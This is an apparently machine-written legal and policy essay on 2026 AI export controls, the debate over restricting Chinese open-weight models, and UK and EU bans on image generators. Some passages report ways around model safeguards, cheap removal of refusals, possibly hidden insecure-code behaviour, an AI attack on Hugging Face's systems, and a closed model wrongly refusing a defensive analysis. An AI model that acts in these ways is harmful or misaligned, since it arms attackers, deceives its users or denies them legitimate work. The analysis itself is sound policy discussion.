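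The government never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Its export-control chief told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that it had only begun the repeal and that the rule would stay in the federal regulations until the process was complete. The law firm Pillsbury explains that GAO accepted this but treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as itself a rule, covered by the law on congressional review. The provision on foreign-made weights was still in the regulations in April 2026. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier, reported that BIS planned to repeal the rule formally by the end of the fiscal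 year on 30 September 2026.

The Trump administration also wanted other countries to adopt American AI, which gave it a policy reason not to restrict open weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, contrasted this goal with policymakers' debate the previous year over banning open-weight models.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

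Less than a year later, the same administration restricted two models that the Diffusion Rule would have let foreign customers use freely. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a public version of its Mythos model, with safeguards against hacking. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the is-informed letter that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Lutnick required a licence for access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

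The two sides disagreed about why this was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the letter was a reluctant last resort.

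Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow way around the safeguards, which exposed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew of the flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

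Both accounts could be partly true, because a tester can find a real way around a safeguard without adding much to what attackers can already do. The main question was whether Fable 5 without its safeguards could do more harm than the other models on the market, and the accounts each side gave in June do not settle it. The political background makes the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order.

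The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions 18 days after the first letter. *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026) describes the fight as resolved "for now".

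### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

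The military intelligence provision fits the order poorly, because the order also cuts off access for people with no apparent tie to military intelligence, such as a Canadian accountant who uses a chatbot. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for applying the provision to every foreigner.

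A more basic problem is that the EAR require licences for exports and similar transfers, and Anthropic had not sent its models anywhere. Rozenshtein considers what Commerce might have been controlling. The weights are the clearest candidate, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. Commerce could also control dangerous answers. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer that explains how to carry out a cyberattack might qualify. Just Security supports this reading, arguing that a schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document.

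The Harvard post objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but not particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help with. Also, until someone asks for an answer, there is only potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release. The theory could justify a rule that Anthropic block certain answers to foreigners, but it is a weak justification for a ban on all use.

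The remaining option, controlling access itself, has the weakest legal basis. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items under the EAR, but the bill was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. The advisory opinions are better evidence that BIS lacks it, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

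Commerce could reply that access amounts to release because rivals can copy a model's abilities by distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard post compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to source code. This is a good response for foreigners inside the United States, but it is weaker for users abroad because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that it sent only the model's answers.

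The post also suggests that Anthropic had a "plausible out" in the published exclusion, but that seems doubtful. Although anyone could use Fable 5, the exclusion requires the software or technology itself to be publicly available, and Anthropic kept the weights private.

Four members of the House, two from each party, pressed Lutnick on some of these points in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which contains twelve questions. They asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip them. They also asked whether the capability that worried officials existed in other models, "including open weight models", that remained unrestricted. An order against one closed model protects little if attackers can download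 a model with the same ability, so Commerce should have been able to answer that question before it sent its own letter.

A court might have answered some of these questions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, the startup that sued over the order, had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on it. The company also had employees in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".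 The government avoided a ruling on that question by backing down, much as it had with encryption.

Under the regulations and BIS's own opinions, Commerce would probably have lost on the question of access. This gives a publisher of open weights only limited help, because the best arguments against the order depend on the weights staying where they were. Someone who sends weights abroad has exported them in the ordinary sense, and needs to rely on the exclusion for published material instead.

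### One model in three places

Suppose an American laboratory has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The model can break into company networks, but the laboratory has received no letter from the Commerce Department, and nobody is enforcing 4E091.

At first, the laboratory keeps the weights on a server in Virginia, and a customer in Lagos types questions and receives text. Under BIS's past opinions, the laboratory is providing a service, not exporting the model. It could still be exporting a particular answer if that answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

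Next, the laboratory shares the weights with a Canadian employee. If the employee works in Toronto, sending the file is an export, but it needs no licence if the weights aren't on the control list. If the employee works in San Francisco, sharing the weights is an export only if they count as technology or source code. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and BIS put 4E091 in the part of its list reserved for technology. But when discussing free speech, Rozenshtein compares weights to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out. The two positions are compatible, because export law and constitutional law use these categories for different purposes, but a laboratory's lawyers would cite the comparison to object code to argue that there was no export.

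A letter like Lutnick's would instead require the laboratory to get a licence before either employee could work with the model, even the one in the California office. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might exclude some of the researchers who could fix the model's safety problems. The Diffusion Rule avoided this by exempting staff.

Finally, the laboratory posts the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence. The weights are now published, so the EAR no longer apply to them, and neither the laboratory nor Hugging Face needs an export licence to let people in any country download them.

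It looks odd that, if Commerce put the weights on its list, the laboratory would need permission to email them to one engineer in Beijing but not to publish them online for anyone to download. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since it keeps BIS from regulating scientific publishing or trying to control what everybody already has. But its drafters had in mind articles and ordinary software, which seldom become more dangerous simply because more people can run them.

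### Could Commerce stop the upload?

The government's best argument under the current rules is that the weights are unpublished until the upload finishes. The exclusion covers technology that "has been made available to the public", so Commerce could say that the upload itself exports an unpublished item and needs a licence.

Other parts of the regulations make this reading hard to defend. They list posting on the internet as a way to publish, and they treat a manuscript as published when its author submits it, before anyone has read it. Until 2016 they also included a question-and-answer section, which told researchers that they needed no licence to send a paper to a foreign publisher, because the rules did not cover technology that the transaction itself made public. BIS added a definition that treats making software available online as an export, but only for encryption, and it would hardly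 have needed that definition if every upload already counted. A laboratory that published its weights today should therefore win a case decided on the text of the regulations.

Commerce could still deter a laboratory from publishing by sending an is-informed letter the day before a planned release, while the weights were on the laboratory's server and plainly subject to the EAR. The laboratory could argue that the letter didn't apply to publication, but if it was wrong, its executives could face criminal charges, and nobody could undo the release. Few companies would take that risk to publish a model a few months earlier. Anthropic complied within hours with an order that had a weaker legal basis.

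Officials may not need a letter to limit a release. On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners.

Amending the published exclusion would be more legally secure. BIS could add a third exception, modelled on the one for gun files, for the weights of models that pass a certain threshold in a hacking or biology test. Those weights would remain under the EAR even after someone posted them, so BIS could require a licence for the release. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set the threshold for models generally by identifying the technical characteristics that concern it and publishing them in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know whether its models were covered.

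BIS could do this quickly. The 2018 Act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to seek public comment first, and BIS used that exemption for the Diffusion Rule. The Act also exempts export-control decisions from the statute under which people normally challenge federal agencies in court, so a developer could argue only that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

If weights are speech, the licence could be challenged as an unconstitutional prior restraint. The lack of court review, which attracts officials to export controls, would then become a weakness, as it did in *Bernstein*. The June letter would be a poor model because Lutnick set no standard for granting a licence and no deadline for a decision. The members of Congress had to ask what criteria the department would use to restore access. BIS would do better to build in the protections Vagle recommends.

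A publisher might borrow another argument from Legion, the startup whose complaint raised the possibility that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The publisher would have to show that the same limit binds Commerce when it acts under the 2018 Act, and that model weights, which people can't read, count as informational under the exemption. Both seem hard to show.

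The Commerce Department could probably lawfully stop the publication of a particularly dangerous American model, but only after changing its rules. A control on all open weights would be much harder to defend, because it would restrict thousands of models that give foreign intelligence services nothing they don't already have.

An export control has to take effect before the weights are uploaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. The last days before a release are an obvious one, because only one company has the weights then. The supply of training chips is another.

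Even a well-timed control would cover only some of the relevant developers. BIS could claim authority over foreign weights trained on American chips, as it did for closed models in the Diffusion Rule. But Moonshot is based in Beijing and has little reason to ask the US government for permission to publish. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can keep its lead by denying its best models to rivals. The case for stopping an American release is stronger when the model is clearly ahead of anything else people can download. In December 2026, an American control would mostly affect models weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already public.

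### China's draft catalogue

Chinese export controls could limit the supply of open weights more than American controls could, because most of the leading publishers are Chinese. On 16 October 2026 China issued a draft catalogue that would prohibit or restrict exports of some AI technologies.

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added personalised recommendation algorithms to the technologies that need a licence, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok by its Chinese owner.

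Posting weights may not count as exporting a technology, even if the technology is in the catalogue. China's regulations define a technology export as a transfer out of the country through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Their examples include licensing a patent, transferring a trade secret and providing technical services. If the hypothetical laboratory were in Beijing, this definition would change the analysis of its three situations.

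- A foreign customer who uses the model through an API receives answers while the weights stay in China. Officials could still call this a technical service, so the definition gives them more room than BIS's past opinions gave Lutnick.
- Copying the weights to a data centre in Singapore for an overseas subsidiary looks much more like an export, because the technology leaves the country as part of a business arrangement.
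- Posting the weights for anyone to download is the hardest to classify. The whole model leaves China, but there is no buyer and no contract apart from the licence. Officials who wanted to cover it could argue that an open licence transfers technology just as a paid one does.

The third case matters most for open weights. Even if the final catalogue left that case unclear, it would still have an effect. A Chinese developer is unlikely to fight its own government in court over the meaning of "trade", so a phone call from an official might be enough to delay a release.

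Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft appeared. If Beijing eventually requires licences for the strongest models, copies already in circulation will remain, but better open-weight models could be released more slowly. A licence requirement would also strengthen the case for an American control, since the United States could no longer expect a Chinese developer to publish a comparable model a few weeks later.

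## Why did Washington consider banning Chinese open-weight models in 2026?

In July 2026, officials in Washington considered several ways to restrict what Americans do with Chinese open-weight models after their release. Washington can only act at that stage, because an American export control can't stop Moonshot from publishing a model in Beijing. The officials and their allies in Congress gave four reasons: the models' dangerous capabilities, censorship and possible hidden behaviour, the copying of American models, and American companies' growing dependence on Chinese suppliers. The complaints about copying and dependence have nothing to do with alignment, because they would apply equally to a perfectly safe model.

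### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for frontend coding, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see. No Chinese model had done that before, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). K3 was also much cheaper than comparable American models. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

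Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 drew worldwide attention. Read literally, the bill would have covered anyone who downloaded R1, but Congress did not pass it. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered narrower measures that year, and that officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked them all. An interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to a trade blacklist, according to *Trump administration holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 Chinese companies*, a summary of a Reuters report.

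By July 2026 some of the officials who had resisted restrictions had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes weeks of debate among Bessent, Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Their options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

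CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* observes that nobody in Washington was pushing for a ban on open weights in general, and that the Chinese models "just happen to be open-weight".

### What each measure would restrict

| Measure | Legal basis | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce's trade blacklist) | Export Administration Regulations | Exporting goods, software or technology to the developer |
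| Sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Paying the developer or otherwise dealing with it |
| Supply-chain rule | Probably a 2019 executive order that relies on IEEPA | Selling, hosting or using the models in business, depending on the wording |
| Liability for hosts | An executive order, which would need a statute behind it | Hosting the models without guaranteeing their security |
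| Procurement ban | Federal control over government purchasing | Use by agencies and their contractors |
| Compulsory disclosure | Not yet specified | Using the models without telling the public |
| Official advisory | None needed | Nothing, though it would discourage use |

The Entity List mainly controls what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it, so Axios overstates the effect on open weights when it writes that listing a Chinese lab would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Anyone in the United States can download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, even though the company is already listed under its older name, Zhipu. A listing would hurt Moonshot by cutting off its lawful access to American chips and software, and would probably scare away some American customers.

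Sanctions would clearly stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its hosted service, but it is less clear that they could stop free downloads. IEEPA covers dealings in property in which a foreign person has an interest, and if nobody holds copyright in weights, it is hard to see what interest Moonshot keeps in a downloaded copy. The act's exemption for informational materials might also protect users. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020, but users of Kimi K3 would have to show that the exemption covers weights.

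A supply-chain rule fits the purpose better. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software and updates in the United States, though existing customers could keep using what they had. A similar rule could bar companies from building Chinese models into their products. It would also rest on IEEPA, so users could raise the same objection about informational materials.

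### Dangerous capability

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, made the fullest case for restriction in a joint report on 20 November. Their evidence of danger is mostly about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the chairmen said it costs about $4,400 to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

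They also cite attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of real misuse than anything available in the summer, although the attacker may have used DeepSeek's hosted service rather than downloaded weights.

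This concern is about unaligned models and has little to do with nationality. An American model of equal ability would be just as useful to a bank robber once someone removed its refusals. A ban on business use would not have protected the Korean banks either.

Banning Chinese open-weight models could harm people defending against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with an American closed model. The model refused because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts.

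### Censorship and hidden behaviour

The evidence of censorship is strong. Before a developer can offer a model to the public in China, it must show the Cyberspace Administration that the model meets strict rules on content. How much this matters abroad depends on what the model is used for. Avoiding discussion of Tiananmen Square doesn't stop a customer service bot from arranging refunds, but it would be a serious fault in a model that summarises news or teaches history.

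Hidden behaviour would be worse, but there is less evidence for it. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This doesn't establish that anyone planted the flaws. They could be a side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects. That would be misalignment, while a deliberate backdoor would not, because the model would be doing what its developer wanted. An American company would need to find the problem in either case, and the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss it.

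Some critics also worry that Chinese models send data to China, which is a reasonable concern about DeepSeek's own app but much less so about downloaded weights. The China technology expert Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that the risk depends on "who owns and operates" the server. Airbnb, for example, runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States.

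Users who have the weights can also correct some of these faults. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek had trained it to avoid. People use essentially the same method to remove safeguards, so a law against all removal of refusals would have banned Perplexity's retraining too.

A rule based on a model's origin makes some sense as a guard against hidden behaviour, at least in sensitive systems. A government can't test for every possible backdoor, and the Pentagon can reasonably distrust software from a rival state. The argument is much weaker for a company that uses a model to sort restaurant menus.

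### Distillation

Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that, according to Anthropic, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million attempts at distillation. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six leading Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale and said their government probably knew.

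Kratsios's specific charge, that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable 5, is much weaker, and Moonshot denies it. Because Lutnick's order took Fable 5 offline for most of June, Moonshot had only about 20 days of access before it launched K3. Lambert, quoted in Just Security, concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models, but distillation doesn't explain everything its engineers have done. In written testimony to the House Select Committee, Chan describes a Moonshot design that handles up to a million tokens with far less memory and computation, which the engineers couldn't have learned to build from a model's answers.

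People also disagree about whether distillation is theft. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, calls it a form of learning and points out that Anthropic itself downloaded pirated books. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't excuse opening thousands of accounts under false names.

American labs forbid customers to use their models' answers to train competing models, so the labs' clearest claim is for breach of contract. A copyright claim looks weak, because no human wrote the answers. Just Security recommends going to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property or use stolen trade secrets. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the Commission's power covers physical articles, not digital files sent over the internet. The Commission therefore probably can't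 block downloaded weights unless Congress changes the law.

The Entity List suits the complaint about distillation better than the others, because it penalises the developer. Bessent said in a post, quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. Neither measure would remove a distilled model from the machines of people who already have it.

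In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill, under which the standards agency NIST would help companies counter distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Commercial dependence

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the past year, according to the House report. The report uses three American companies as examples and doesn't appear to accuse any of breaking the law.

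- Airbnb uses Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and for summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs.

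The chairmen compare this to Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread among small American carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a downloaded model keeps working even if Alibaba stops publishing, so an American company mainly depends on China for the next version. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one deeply embedded model might take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer.

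That dependence could still become expensive. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. In the ranking they consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Better American models would solve this problem without a ban. A ban imposed before they exist would raise costs for every company that now uses Qwen and shift much of Qwen's business to the closed labs.

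### The letter and Anthropic's reply

The closed labs' stake in the outcome became the main issue in the industry. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused them of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A later copy of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also lists Amazon, SpaceX, DoorDash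 and Venice, which sells access to an uncensored model. Nearly 200 startups separately objected to broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

The letter never mentions China. It argues that open weights lower costs, keep companies from being locked into one supplier, and give defenders models as capable as those attackers use. It concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but rejects prohibition as a solution. It also defends distillation as a common technique and asks the government to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

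Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and DoorDash saves money by using them. Anthropic's revenue depends on closed models. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to judge the arguments separately from the people making them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and says that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei's greatest fear is an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI, and such a government could train its model in secret and never publish the weights. Amodei supports three other measures:

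- Keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.
- Cracking down on industrial-scale distillation.
- Requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Amodei also disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He argues that in biology, an attacker might soon be able to turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defences would take years. The letter's reasoning is almost entirely about software.

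Masnick's headline gives the opposing view, that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". This is partly true. With fewer chips and no distillation, Chinese developers would publish weaker models, and American users would lose cheap alternatives. Mandatory testing could also effectively ban any developer that refused to take part, and Amodei admits that testing would work only if it were global and China agreed to it.

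But Masnick's charge goes too far. Chip controls and action against distillation restrict training, and testing restricts publication. None of the three would make it illegal to possess or run a model that is already public. The testing rule would exempt less capable models and wouldn't limit how good a model that passed could be. How far it restricted open models would depend on the pass mark, which Amodei doesn't specify. No capable open model would pass if a regulator failed every model whose refusals a user could remove, but many would if the regulator measured what a modified copy could do.

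Just Security takes a similar position, although it suspects Anthropic of using the issue of distillation to get rid of Chinese competitors. It endorses the testing proposal and would allow Chinese models that pass onto the American market. Of the proposals made that summer, testing deals most directly with dangerous capability, because it would treat an equally dangerous American model the same way. It would not address distillation or dependence, which need different remedies.

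### From a ban to procurement

After the industry protested, the administration retreated and turned to making American models more competitive. In September a bill advanced in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, a legal protection from liability for those who meet certain conditions. This could address open-source developers' main complaint about SB 1047. Its effect on safety would depend on the conditions, which should include testing a deliberately modified copy of the model as well as training the model to refuse harmful requests.

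The House chairmen did not call for a general ban either. Their 12 recommendations begin with building an American open-weight alternative. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. Other recommendations cover sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit distillation and testing Chinese models systematically.

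The procurement ban has a firm legal basis because the government may generally choose what it buys. Airbnb could still use Qwen for its customers. The hard part is deciding what counts as a Chinese model. Qwen clearly counts, but Composer 2 is an American product built on a Moonshot model, and many other models derive from Qwen. If the ban covers every derivative, contractors will need the bill of materials to know whether they comply. If it covers only models that come directly from China, an American company could avoid it by retraining and renaming a Chinese model.

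*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed an even milder measure, making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. Disclosure would have helped Cursor's customers know what they were buying, whatever their view of China. But customers can't learn from a notice that names only the country whether anyone has tested the model or which server their data goes to.

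As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have banned private use of any Chinese open-weight model. A wider procurement ban would most likely come through the annual defence bill, because the previous one, according to an essay in Lawfare, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Congress was still working on the new bill at that point.

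## Which models are already illegal because of their purpose?

Britain and the European Union have begun to outlaw some models because of their purpose, whereas a procurement ban would sort models by country. So far these laws all concern sexual images. Britain has banned tools for making fake intimate pictures of real people since 29 June 2026. The EU's ban on "nudification" systems, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, has applied since 2 December. Britain's Parliament has also passed a stricter offence covering generators of child sexual abuse images, but the government had not brought it into force by late August and does not appear to have done so since.

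### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

In the UK, it is already a crime to make, possess or share abuse images, even if an AI model generated them, but it is not yet a crime to own a model built to produce them. The Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who train ordinary image models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models to each other. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

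Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images, or for helping to create them. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply the thing. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of weights counts. The part about helping to create images matters because people often share LoRAs, small add-on files that change what an image model produces but can't generate anything on their own.

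Prosecutors have to prove what the generator was for, but not that the defendant meant to create an image. A person who possessed or supplied it has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Someone who received it without asking for it also has a defence to possession if they prove that they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. People who make or adapt a generator have neither defence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

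Until ministers bring the section into force, nobody can be prosecuted under it, and the police have to rely on the older offences about images.

The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act has no exemption for developers, but a company that publishes a general image model hasn't made it to generate abuse images. That probably stays true even if the company later learns that offenders prefer its model.

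### The reasonable person test

The offence already in force, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, applies in England and Wales to anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers to supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. A court decides what the tool is for by asking what a reasonable person would think, given all the circumstances. A disclaimer such as "for artistic use only" would therefore do little to protect a seller who advertises the tool with fake nude images of celebrities.

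Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession is not an offence. The Home Office published its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), only on 15 October, so any prosecutions are probably at an early stage.

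An open-weight publisher can take the steps needed for this defence only before release, for example by removing nudity from the training data. A court might accept that as all the publisher could reasonably do, or it might decide that publishing the weights was itself unreasonable when the publisher could have offered a hosted service. The publisher of a general image model shouldn't need the defence, because a reasonable person wouldn't think the model was supplied for making fake nudes. The publisher of a model retrained on pornography and advertised as good at copying faces might need it.

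### What the EU ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act. One covers systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to providers, who put systems on the market or into service, and to deployers, who use them.

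A provider breaks the rules if its system is intended to generate the forbidden material. Whatever the system's purpose, a provider also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that people can get without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second rule goes further than either British offence because it can cover a general model whose developer had no bad intentions.

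It is less clear whether the prohibition covers a downloadable model. The prohibitions apply to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds something like a user interface. The prohibitions would therefore cover weights packaged with a program that generates pictures, but might not cover the weights alone. But according to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, a provider's duty to fix problems should take account of how it distributes the system, "such as open-source releases". The drafters evidently expected the prohibitions to cover some open releases. The AI Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems also doesn't extend to prohibited practices.

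Another gap concerns hobbyists. Under the AI Act, a system is supplied on the market only if this happens in the course of a commercial activity, even if the system is free. A company that gives away a model to attract customers probably meets this condition, but an anonymous person who uploads a LoRA for fun may not.

The hardest question for open models is what counts as a significant modification. If a user can switch off a filter by deleting one line of code, the filter is probably not an adequate safeguard. Retraining a model on thousands of images probably is a significant modification, so the original developer wouldn't be responsible for the result. Downloading somebody else's LoRA and loading it with a click falls between these cases, because it changes the model's output a great deal with almost no effort from the user. The regulation doesn't specify whether significance depends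 on the size of the change or on the effort it takes. If it depends on effort, developers of most open image models that can generate pictures of people will struggle to comply.

The recitals list "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards, and it is one of the few that still work after a model is published. In 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users complained about the results, and the company loosened the filter within weeks. Under the new ban, a company in that position would have a much stronger reason to keep the filter.

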